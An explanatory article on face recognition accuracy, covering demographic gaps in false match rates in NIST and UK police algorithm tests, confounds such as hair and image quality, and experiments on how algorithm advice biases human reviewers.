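Systems that follow a person from one camera to the next often compare whole bodies, because the faces in the footage are small. If the training pictures of each person all come from one day, the network can learn to identify people by their clothes. It may then lose track of someone who takes off a jacket, or treat two people in the same uniform as one person.

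Glasses and make-up can similarly mislead when a network predicts a trait from a face. The best-known dispute about this began with *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images* (2018). Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski took about 35,000 photographs from a US dating site, computed embeddings with a network trained to recognise faces, and fitted a simple classifier to them. Given photographs of one gay and one heterosexual person of the same sex, the classifier correctly picked the gay person 81 percent of the time for men and 71 percent for women. Human judges were correct 61 percent of the time for men and 54 percent for women.

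Identifying the gay person in a pair with one gay and one heterosexual person is easier than finding gay people in a population. Suppose that 70 men in 1,000 are gay and that a classifier correctly labels 81 percent of gay men and 81 percent of heterosexual men. It would correctly label 57 gay men but also label 177 heterosexual men as gay, so about three quarters of the men it labels as gay would be heterosexual.

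Wang and Kosinski reported that the classifier used both grooming and fixed features such as nose shape, and they linked the fixed features to hormones before birth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell replied in an essay the same year that grooming, glasses and camera angle could explain much of the result. A photograph taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, and they argued that heterosexual men more often photograph themselves that way. They also surveyed 8,000 Americans about their habits, and found that they could tell which of two women was a lesbian 63 percent of the time just from whether each wore eye shadow. Adding six more yes-or-no questions raised this to 70 percent, close to the classifier's result for women.

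The survey shows that such cues are informative enough, but not that the classifier used them. John Leuner's replication (2019) tested this more directly, with 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. His network reached 68 percent accuracy for men and 77 percent for women. Its predictions held up when he compared pictures of the same person with different make-up, glasses, facial hair or head angles, which counts against the simplest version of the reply. But a model given only heavily blurred faces still reached 63 and 72 percent, so much of the information was in overall colour and brightness, which depend on lighting and presentation as well as on the face. Dating photographs evidently carry information about sexual orientation, but it is still unclear how much of it comes from the shape of the face. None of these results shows that the method would work on passport photographs, which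 people don't choose to attract a partner.

### How a small shift multiplies false matches

Crowded embeddings can produce large differences between groups without any single misleading cue. Assume that the similarity scores of pairs of different people follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The false match rate at threshold $t$ is then

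$$\text{FMR} = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Let the standard deviation be 0.1 in two groups, with a mean of 0 in group A and 0.1 in group B. At a threshold of 0.4, a false match in group A needs a score four standard deviations above the mean, but in group B three are enough. The rate in group B is therefore about 43 times as high:

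| Threshold | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 44 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 741 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 31,600 | 110 |

Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer in both groups but increases the ratio between their error rates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* distinguishes this ratio from the absolute difference between the rates. The ratio hardly matters if a phone makes one error in a billion attempts for one group and two in a billion for another, but it can matter a great deal in a large search. When a person who is not in the gallery is compared with 1,000 images from their own group at a threshold of 0.4, the chance of at least one false match is 3 percent for group A and 74 percent for group B.

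A threshold of 0.5 for group B alone would give it the same false match rate as group A, but the system would then miss more of group B's genuine matches. Real scores don't follow the bell curve exactly, and the result depends on the far end of the curve, where the fit is worst. The example shows how a small shift can have a large effect, but we can't use it to predict the error rates of a particular product.

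The shift could have several causes. Embeddings keep information about gender and other shared attributes, which can place members of a group closer together. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a network trained on few members of a group may never learn to tell them apart. But training on equal numbers of people from each group doesn't guarantee equal accuracy.

### Hair, beards and the visible face

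Kevin Bowyer and his colleagues at the University of Notre Dame have studied why face networks tend to make more errors on women than on men, a well-documented gap. The networks tend to give higher similarity scores to pairs of different women than to pairs of different men, which causes more false matches. They also tend to give lower scores to two pictures of the same woman than to two pictures of the same man, which causes more misses. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested ArcFace, as well as a commercial system and a network trained on equal numbers of women and men, and found that balanced training did not remove the gap.

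The researchers then measured how much of the face each picture showed. Women's hair more often covered the ears and the sides of the face, so their pictures showed less of it. To compare women and men fairly, they masked the outer area in all pictures and paired each picture of a woman with the picture of a man with the most similar visible area. After this, the network missed women in the police-style photographs no more often than men, and sometimes less often. In a collection of internet pictures of Asian celebrities, the gap narrowed but remained. Make-up also lowered the scores for two pictures of the same person, and balancing the pictures for make-up further improved the results for women.

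But false matches remained more common among women. Albiero and colleagues concluded from a clustering experiment that women's faces are inherently more alike than men's. The same research group soon offered another explanation in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022), which is that beards and baldness make men look different from each other. In their police-style photographs, a program detected facial hair in 70 percent of the pictures of white men and 90 percent of those of Black men. Pictures of two different men got lower similarity scores on average when only one of them had a beard, so there were fewer false matches among men. The drawback is that a man who shaves off his beard also scores lower against his own earlier picture.

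To remove the effect, the researchers dropped all pictures of bald or bearded people and kept only pairs of a woman's and a man's picture in which the hair covered nearly the same area. The table gives the distance between women's and men's average different-person scores, in standard deviations:

| Network and pictures | Before balancing | After balancing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, white, police-style | 0.246 | 0.185 | −24% |
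| ArcFace, Black, police-style | 0.509 | 0.129 | −75% |
| ArcFace, white, university collection | 0.224 | 0.061 | −73% |
| Balanced training, white, police-style | 0.287 | 0.113 | −61% |
| Balanced training, Black, police-style | 0.410 | 0.085 | −79% |
| Balanced training, white, university collection | 0.204 | 0.023 | −89% |

Bhatta and colleagues treat these percentages as reductions in the gap in false match rates, but that gap doesn't shrink by the same percentage as the distance. If the threshold lies four standard deviations above the men's average, as for group A in the worked example, reducing the distance from 0.509 to 0.129 lowers the ratio of women's false match rate to men's from 7.6 to 1.7. In the weakest case, the ratio falls only from 2.7 to 2.1. That case is also the least certain, because random selections of the same number of pictures had an average distance of 0.235, not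 far above the balanced set's 0.185.

The program that detected facial hair was also unreliable: it classified only 32 of 100 clean-shaven Black men as clean-shaven, so the balanced set leaves out many men who belonged in it. Hair still seems to explain a good part of the gap, more for some groups than for others. But explaining the gap with balanced test pictures doesn't reduce errors in actual use, where people's beards and hairstyles still differ.

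### The algorithm behind UK police searches

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) describes a test of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, the software UK police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office commissioned the test and published the report in December 2025. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs divided equally between Asian, Black and white women and men. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

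With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The second set of searches shows how often the system returns somebody when it should return nobody. The table gives this false alarm rate for different groups, next to the share of people in the gallery whom the system found:

| Threshold | Found | False alarms, all | Asian | Black | White | Black women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
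| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Press accounts often quote a single row of these results. Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*, for example, gives the rates of 5.5, 4.0 and 0.04 percent without mentioning that they apply at a threshold of 0.8. The rate for Black people was about four times that for white people at 0.7 and more than 130 times at 0.8, while at 0.9 there were no false alarms. The average for Black people also combines very different rates for women, at 9.9 percent, and men, at 0.4 percent.

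The ratio of more than 130 is very uncertain. The rate for white people has a standard error as large as the rate itself, as would happen if all their false alarms came from a single volunteer. One more such volunteer could have halved the ratio. It is much more certain that a gap exists, because the laboratory found the difference between white people and the other two groups statistically significant.

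The results at a threshold of 0.9 don't describe police practice. The Home Office reports in its *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test that the algorithm finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches at the police's setting. In the table, the system reaches 99 percent only at thresholds of 0.8 and below, so the police's setting appears to be lower than 0.9. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces pressed for a setting known to be biased because a more accurate one returned fewer potential suspects.

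A stricter threshold also makes the system miss some groups more often than others. At a threshold of 0.9, it found 99.0 percent of the Asian men in the gallery but only 83.0 percent of the Black men. A miss usually does little harm to the person in the picture, but it can leave investigators without a lead.

### Whose pictures appear on the candidate list

When police search for an unknown suspect, a false match harms the person whose photograph the system wrongly returns from the gallery. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so the mix of wrong candidates depends on whom the police search for as well as on the algorithm.

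The National Physical Laboratory estimated this mix for searches that follow the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. The left column below comes from the arrest numbers that the laboratory used, and the right column shows who would be the top wrong candidate at a threshold of 0.7:

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7.2% | 27% |
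| Black women | 1.0% | 9% |
| Black men | 8.6% | 16% |
| White women | 13.3% | 14% |
| White men | 69.2% | 29% |

White men are the largest group of wrong candidates because police search for them most often. But Black women appear about nine times as often as expected from their share of arrests, and Asian men nearly four times as often. If the searches had covered all six groups equally, Black women would have made up 37 percent of the wrong candidates and white men 4 percent.

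This estimate assumes the test's balanced gallery. The real database has a different mix of groups, and a group with more images in a gallery supplies more lookalikes. The harm also falls on different people when an officer photographs someone in the street and searches for them on the spot, because a false match may lead the officer to detain or question the person photographed.

### A newer algorithm on the same pictures

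The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the algorithm that the Home Office has chosen for a new national service. The volunteers, the searches and the composition of the gallery were the same. The lowest score for a right match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051, so any threshold between them gave perfect results for every group. (These numbers are on a different scale from Cognitec's.)

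Differences between groups reappear outside that range, but they are smaller. At a threshold that gave an overall false alarm rate of 2 percent, the rate was 2.4 percent for Black people and 1.5 percent for white people. With Cognitec, at an overall rate of 2.7 percent, the rate was 5.5 percent for Black people and 0.04 percent for white people. The newer algorithm therefore reduced both the ratio and the absolute difference. Black women still had the highest false alarm rate at several settings. At an overall rate of 5 percent, the rate was 9.1 percent for Black women and 3.2 percent for white women. The laboratory did not find the variation between ethnic and gender groups significant at that setting (p = 0.068), but the test included only 60 Black women, so this is weak evidence that the groups are equal.

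In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office states that at some settings the algorithm is highly accurate, with no significant variation between groups. This is correct for the test images, but the police gallery has about 19 million images, over 100 times as many as the test gallery. Suppose the true false alarm rate against the test gallery's 180,000 images is one in 10,000 searches, low enough that 3,914 searches could easily produce no errors. If every comparison is independent, the rate against 19 million images is about 1 percent. UK forces run around 25,000 searches a month, so if none of the people they looked for were in the gallery, about 260 searches a month would return a false match.

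Other evidence also suggests that bias has decreased, but doesn't settle how much remains. Biometric Update notes in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that the tested version of Cognitec's software was several releases old, and quotes the company as claiming that later versions have much less bias. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* tested software for live cameras at thresholds of 50, 55 and 63, and found no statistically significant differences between groups at 55 and 63.

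### What NIST finds across many algorithms

NIST tests far more algorithms on far more people, but its main comparison of groups uses pairs of pictures instead of searches. It covers over a billion pairs of good photographs of different people, and uses country of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the results as of March 2025, the average false match rate among the ten best algorithms was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. It was about 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and about 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. Misses varied much less between groups.

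The best algorithm's false match rate ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65. That ratio of 358 compares two of the most extreme groups. Estimates from small groups are noisy, and dividing one by another adds more noise. Cameras may also differ between countries, and a photograph filed under the wrong name can be counted as a false match. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice his company finds differences of about 1.5 times between racial groups, but this is an unpublished figure from a vendor. The evidence for a substantial gap is strong, but its size depends on the pictures and the threshold.

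The measured effect of age depends on whom the test compares. In the UK Cognitec test, volunteers aged 42 and over had the lowest false alarm rate, 0.1 percent at a threshold of 0.8, whereas NIST finds more false matches among older people. NIST compares people with others of the same age group. In the UK test, three quarters of the people in the gallery were 40 or under, so older volunteers had fewer lookalikes in it.

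The Federation of American Scientists traced successive versions of algorithms from companies with at least four entries in NIST's tests. As accuracy improved, the absolute differences in error rates between groups shrank. Some companies also reduced the ratio between groups' error rates within two or three years, which shows that developers can reduce it, but for others the ratio stayed the same or increased despite better overall accuracy.

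### What poor pictures change

These tests mostly use good photographs, but police often have only a frame from a security camera. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) blurred or shrank the probe images in searches of police-style photographs. Everyone they searched for was in the gallery, and the system always returned the highest-scoring candidate. Poor image quality lowered the right person's score but hardly changed the scores of wrong people, so a wrong person came first more often. With ArcFace and the strongest blur, this happened in over 1 percent of searches for women. When the face was only 28 by 28 pixels, it happened in over 10 percent.

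The gap between women and men was much larger than the gap between Black and white people. Black men had the widest separation between scores for photos of the same person and scores for photos of different people, although their false match rate at a fixed threshold was higher than white men's. That rate depends only on how high the scores for different people are, while a search ranks the right person first if they score higher than everyone else.

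*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) degraded artificial faces step by step and searched for each one in a gallery of 167, using ArcFace with a fixed threshold for declaring a match. Misses increased as quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. False matches were most common near the original quality and became rarer as the pictures got worse, because all the similarity scores fell. But low contrast and excessive brightness could produce many false matches. When a search fails on a blurred picture, a system with a threshold will therefore often miss the person, whereas a system that always returns a list will return wrong candidates.

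Error rates were higher for women and for Black people, and highest for Black women. The size of these gaps is uncertain because the faces were artificial. Only about 5 percent of the generated faces were Black, and the generator's settings limited how much faces could vary, so the generator may have made some groups look more alike than they are.

Cuellar and colleagues argue that face recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. They cite a false positive rate of 0.0001 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for fingerprint comparison. But the rate for faces comes from high-quality images, and the number of false matches grows with the size of the gallery searched.

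No large collection of surveillance pictures with known identities and demographic labels exists, so nobody has measured well how error rates in police searches differ between demographic groups. The Federation of American Scientists cites some evidence that these differences grow as recognition becomes harder. Blur and resolution are easy to measure before a search, and Bhatta and colleagues propose using these measurements to set a minimum quality for probe images and testing that minimum separately for each algorithm and gallery.

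## How does a system's answer change what a person decides?

When a face recognition system reports a false match, the person who reviews it may be the only one who can notice the error. To study how well people notice such errors, psychologists use the face-matching task, in which participants decide whether two photographs of unfamiliar faces show the same person.

People often make mistakes when judging whether two photographs show the same person. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reviews earlier studies in which participants got 10 to 20 percent of pairs wrong with good photographs, and often more than 30 percent when the photographs varied as much as they do in practice. In one of these studies, passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, and individual officers ranged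 from 57 to 95 percent correct.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer who answers "same" to every pair never rejects a genuine match, but also accepts every impostor. The percentage of correct answers doesn't show whether a reviewer is bad at comparing faces or leans too far towards one answer. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the two. It uses the hit rate $H$, which is the share of same-person pairs that the reviewer calls "same", and the false alarm rate $F$, which is the share of different-person pairs that the reviewer calls "same":

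$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point below which a share $p$ of the area under a standard bell curve lies. The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the reviewer tells the two kinds of pair apart, and is 0 for someone who guesses. The response bias $c$ is negative for a reviewer who leans towards "same" and positive for one who leans towards "different".

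Suppose a reviewer has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.20. Since $z(0.80)$ is 0.84 and $z(0.20)$ is −0.84, the sensitivity is 1.68 and the bias is 0. When the screen shows the word "match" next to each pair, the rates rise to 0.90 and 0.34. The sensitivity is then 1.28 + 0.41 = 1.69, almost unchanged, but the bias is −0.43. The reviewer compares faces as well as before but accepts a weaker resemblance as proof of identity.

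*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reports this pattern in an experiment with 376 volunteers at a test facility in Maryland. The volunteers rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers said came from either a computer or a human. Each pair was labeled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels contained no information about who was in the pictures.

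The labels moved the ratings by a full step on the scale but did not change the volunteers' ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart. This counts against Fysh and Bindemann's (2018) suggestion that labels do harm by distracting people from the faces, because distraction should have reduced that ability. The supposed source of the labels made no difference, although volunteers said they trusted people less than computers to identify faces.

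### When the advice is usually right

Real systems are right much more often than those labels, so leaning towards their answers can make a reviewer more accurate. Suppose that the word "different" shifts the reviewer in the example by the same amount in the other direction, to a hit rate of 0.66 and a false alarm rate of 0.10. The reviewer is then correct on 90 percent of pairs when the system is right and on 66 percent when it is wrong. If $p$ is the system's accuracy, and $a$ and $b$ are the reviewer's accuracy with right and wrong advice, the reviewer's overall accuracy is

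$$A = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

With a system that is right 93 percent of the time, this gives 0.93 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.66 = 0.88. The advice raises the reviewer's accuracy from 80 to 88 percent, but the system alone reaches 93 percent. To do better than the system, a reviewer who catches 66 percent of its errors would have to accept more than 95 percent of its right answers. Even a reviewer who caught every error would have to accept more than 92 percent of the right answers.

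Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments with online participants in the UK, with between 38 and 53 people in each group. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with the words "Computer says" and an answer on the screen. Control groups judged the second set without advice and did not improve. The advice came from a real network that had classified every pair correctly, so the researchers reversed some of its answers to create errors. In most of the experiments, they chose the pairs whose similarity scores were closest to the threshold. The results for the groups with advice were as follows:

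| Advice | System alone | Participants before | Participants with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Answer and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Accuracy disclosed | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Poor system, accuracy disclosed | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor system, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
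| Errors on pairs easy for people | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Errors on pairs hard for people | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Every accurate system helped, but no group was as accurate as the system it worked with. In the first row, participants got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong, while the system got two wrong, so they must have rejected at least a dozen of its correct answers, even though the researchers had told them how accurate it was.

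The two rows for easy and hard errors come from an experiment designed to give people the best chance of beating the system. One version of the system made errors only on pairs that at least 89 percent of earlier participants had judged correctly without its help. Carragher and Hancock expected people to correct these obvious mistakes and accept the system's answers on the hard pairs. But participants did worse than the system, and they judged the easy pairs less accurately when the system gave the wrong answer.

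The poor system did not reduce participants' accuracy, whether or not they knew how poor it was. They seem to have noticed that it was often wrong and given its answers little weight. This is encouraging, but people have far fewer chances to notice errors when a system is wrong on two pairs in 84 than when it is wrong on nearly half.

### Real errors from a real algorithm

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used real errors made by an algorithm. They ran FaceNet, a freely available network, on 200 pairs of photographs of men, half from a Glasgow collection of white faces and half from a collection of Arab faces. FaceNet could not process two pairs and was right on 92.9 percent of the rest. Eleven of its 14 errors were on the Arab faces.

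In the first of three experiments, 94 participants, mostly German students, judged 192 pairs in four blocks. One block had no advice. In the other three, all the advice came from FaceNet, but the researchers said it came from algorithms that were 95 percent accurate, 70 percent accurate or of unknown accuracy. Participants did better with advice than without, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant for the supposed 70 percent algorithm. Their performance did not differ significantly between the three blocks with advice. Since disclosing the true accuracy made no difference in Carragher and Hancock's experiments either, an accuracy figure seems to do little to help people decide when to trust an answer.

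Participants' accuracy was 19.3 points lower when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and lower than their average without advice. This looks like automation bias, which means following a machine's answer when one's own judgement should overrule it, but the pairs that FaceNet got wrong may also have been harder for people, so some of the drop could have occurred without advice. Carragher and Hancock avoided this problem by showing the same pairs to different people with the right answer, the wrong answer or none. Accuracy rose with the right answer and fell with the wrong one, and the effect was larger for difficult pairs.

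The participants' average accuracy stayed below FaceNet's in every block, but individuals varied widely. Of the 94 participants, 30 did better than FaceNet with no advice, and 40 did with advice of unknown accuracy. The photographs were good and taken only minutes apart, so more people would probably do worse than FaceNet with a passport picture several years old.

### When almost every pair is a match

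At a border, nearly every traveller is the person in the passport, but in most experiments half the face pairs show two different people. Kokje and colleagues therefore varied the share of mismatched pairs in their second experiment. Each of the 78 participants judged three blocks of 40 pairs, in which 50, 10 or 5 percent showed different people. The researchers did not tell them these percentages. Three pieces of advice in each block were wrong.

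Participants were again less accurate when the advice was wrong, and less accurate on different-person pairs than on same-person pairs. The share of different-person pairs did not significantly affect accuracy. But participants were clearly biased towards answering "same" when different-person pairs were rare, and showed little bias when these pairs made up half the block.

This bias reduces the total number of errors but lets more impostors through. Suppose the reviewer from the first example checks 1,000 travellers, 50 of them impostors. If the reviewer accepts 80% of honest travellers and 20% of impostors, 190 honest travellers are wrongly stopped and 10 impostors are admitted. If those rates rise to 90% and 34%, the reviewer stops only 95 honest travellers but admits 17 impostors. Total errors fall from 200 to 112, so someone who measured only overall accuracy would see an improvement.

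The finding that accuracy did not change is less secure than the finding about bias. The two blocks with few impostors contained only four and two different-person pairs, and in each block the advice was wrong for just one of those pairs. Each block also used different faces, so the difficulty of a few pairs could have hidden an effect.

### Showing the similarity score

A similarity score could help a reviewer by showing which answers were close calls. In Kokje and colleagues' third experiment, 75 participants rated 160 pairs on a six-point scale from "definite mismatch" to "definite match". They saw FaceNet's answer for every pair, and for half of the pairs they also saw a similarity percentage.

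Average accuracy was 1.13 points higher with the percentages. The gain came entirely from pairs on which FaceNet was right. When FaceNet was wrong, accuracy was slightly, but not significantly, lower with the percentages than without them. Across both conditions, participants were 29.2 points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice.

Most of FaceNet's wrong answers had scores close to its threshold, so reviewers could have used the percentages to decide which pairs to check more carefully. Instead, participants became more certain of their answers overall and followed the algorithm more often.

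Carragher and Hancock had also tested similarity scores. They told participants that the threshold was 0.50 and gave the system's two wrong answers scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than any other scores. The group with scores did slightly better than the group without them, but the difference was not significant. A third study, by Mueller and colleagues, showed the score without the verdict. Kokje and colleagues report that this made people's answers less biased but no more accurate. The verdict itself may pull people towards an answer, in which case a score next to it mostly adds to its authority.

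### Choosing from a list of wrong people

Police searches usually return several candidates, and the right person may not be among them. Carragher and Hancock describe an earlier experiment in which a commercial system chose the eight most similar faces from a database of millions for each probe image. Participants found the right person in only 45 percent of the lists that included them, and correctly said that no face matched in 45 percent of the lists that did not. Passport staff who used such a system every day also made errors on more than half of the lists.

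*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested the effect of information about candidates that has nothing to do with their faces. In the study, 149 online participants in the US compared each surveillance camera picture of a real suspect with three candidates. All the candidates were lookalikes that the researchers had found online, so the correct answer was always "none of them".

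In one task, the researchers randomly gave the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, supposedly from a face recognition program. In the other, they randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time, and one as having served in the Coast Guard. Participants rated each candidate's resemblance to the suspect from 1 to 7 and then chose one candidate or none:

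| Information about the candidate | Average resemblance | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar crimes in the past | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The shares cover only participants who chose someone, which was 74 percent in the first task and 57 percent in the second. A high score made participants rate a candidate as looking more like the suspect but did not make them more likely to choose him. A criminal record raised these ratings slightly and made participants more likely to choose the candidate.

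It is too early to conclude that a criminal record misleads people more than a score does. The scores always appeared with white faces and the biographies with Black faces, and most participants were white, so the biography task may have been harder for them. All three scores were also high, which could have suggested that any of the candidates was a good match. Many participants were inattentive: only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had read. That might explain why so many chose the man who had been in prison when the crime took place. The experiment still shows that a reviewer's opinion of how alike two faces are can be affected by what else is on the screen.

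### Time pressure and difficult pictures

People rely more on a system when they have less information of their own. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 78 pairs of faces to 129 online participants in the US, with each pair visible for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer after the faces disappeared. They then saw the answer of a system they knew to be 92.3 percent accurate, and they could change their own answer.

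Average accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 percent. The advice helped most when participants had seen the faces for only two seconds, and the final results were similar at every speed:

| Viewing time | Final accuracy | Pairs on which participants changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 79.8% | 14.8% |

When the system was wrong, participants often gave up a correct answer. Hua and colleagues had expected this to happen more under time pressure. Accuracy on these pairs fell by 44 percent of its initial value with two seconds of viewing and by 31 percent with ten, but the difference was not significant. With only two system errors at each viewing time, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Participants could not look at the faces again after seeing the advice, although a police reviewer normally could, so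 the results may exaggerate how readily reviewers give up a correct answer.

Participants mostly changed their answers when they were unsure. When they had guessed, they switched to the system's answer on 30 percent of the pairs it got right and 33 percent of those it got wrong. When they had felt certain, they switched on 6.7 percent of both. These figures include pairs on which the participant and the system already agreed, so they don't measure exactly how well people detect errors. But they suggest that people followed the system based on how unsure they felt, not on any sign that it was right.

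Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, varied the difficulty of the faces and the accuracy of the system. They recruited 320 people in five European countries, who each judged 30 pairs, saw a suggestion with a similarity score, and could then revise their answer. One set of pairs was of normal difficulty and the other was hard. The researchers produced the less accurate systems by reversing the answers of a good one:

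| System's accuracy | Normal pairs, before and after advice | Hard pairs, before and after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% → 80% | 58% → 65% |
| 50% | 69% → 66% | 55% → 56% |
| 5% | 64% → 61% | 54% → 38% |

On the normal pairs, participants mostly ignored the system that was nearly always wrong and rated it less useful. On the hard pairs, it misled them badly, but they found it about as useful as the accurate one. People seem to judge a system partly by checking its answers on pairs they can solve themselves, which doesn't work when they can solve few of them.

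Each figure in the table comes from only 20 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. In both sets, 24 of the 30 pairs showed the same person, so someone who always answered "same" would have scored 80 percent, as good as the best result in the table. The drop from 54 to 38 percent is large enough to take seriously, but no agency would knowingly use a system that is wrong 95 percent of the time. A more realistic danger is a generally accurate system that is wrong on a particular kind of picture, such as blurred frames from a security camera, which people also find hard.

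### Combining independent judgements

Averaging people's judgements with a system's can work better than showing people the system's answer. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips and colleagues collected judgements from people and algorithms separately and then combined them mathematically, a procedure called fusion. The combined judgements were more accurate than those of either people or algorithms alone. In the experiments with advice, people saw the system's answer and combined it with their own impression in their heads, and on average they did worse than the system.

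Fusion needs more than a yes or no from each side. Imagine that a reviewer is right 80 percent of the time, an algorithm is right 93 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the algorithm is right in

$$\frac{0.93 \times 0.20}{0.93 \times 0.20 + 0.07 \times 0.80} = 77\%$$

of cases. The best rule is then always to follow the algorithm, and the reviewer adds nothing. The reviewer can contribute only if both sides also report how strong the evidence is. A reviewer who is certain that two faces differ can then outweigh an algorithm whose score is barely above the threshold.

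In a simple model, both the reviewer and the algorithm give a graded rating that follows a bell curve for each kind of pair. With the best possible weights, their combined sensitivity is

$$d'_{\text{both}} = \sqrt{\frac{d_h^2 + d_a^2 - 2\rho\, d_h d_a}{1 - \rho^2}}$$

where $d_h$ is the human's sensitivity, $d_a$ is the algorithm's, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is high if pairs that look misleadingly alike to one also look misleadingly alike to the other. Let the reviewer's sensitivity be 1.68, as in the first example, and the algorithm's 2.93, which corresponds to 92.9 percent accuracy. If their errors are unrelated, the combined sensitivity is 3.38, or about 95.4 percent accuracy, so the combination removes roughly a third of the algorithm's errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined sensitivity is 2.94 and practically all of the gain has gone.

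It matters that the reviewer decides before seeing the algorithm's answer, because a judgement made afterwards partly repeats the algorithm's, including its mistakes. Averaging the two then counts the same evidence twice. If a reviewer sees the word "match" and then finds the faces alike, their agreement with the algorithm is also much weaker evidence of a match than if they had seen only the photographs.

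The same principle applies to groups of people. Carragher and Hancock cite research in which averaging separate judgements from many observers gave better results than the best individuals achieved alone. But Howard and colleagues report from an earlier study that when two people work on a pair of faces together, the better of the two limits what the team can achieve.

Hua and colleagues asked participants for a first answer before showing them the system's advice. This preserves an independent judgement only if someone records and uses that first answer. Participants could replace it after seeing the advice, and their final answers were still far less accurate than the system's. Carragher and Hancock say that any procedure for combining a person's answer with the system's would need a way for people to flag glaring errors. Otherwise, a weighted average could override a reviewer who can see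 that the two people being compared are of different sexes.

### Do people and algorithms fail on the same faces?

Even a reviewer who has not seen the algorithm's answer may make the same mistakes as the algorithm, because both work from the same pictures. Carragher and Hancock compared a network's similarity scores for 168 pairs of faces with the accuracy of 383 people who had judged the pairs without help. For same-person pairs, the correlation was 0.56, so people tended to be right more often about pairs that the network scored as more alike. For different-person pairs, it was −0.27, so people were somewhat more likely to mistake two people for one when the network scored the pair as more alike.

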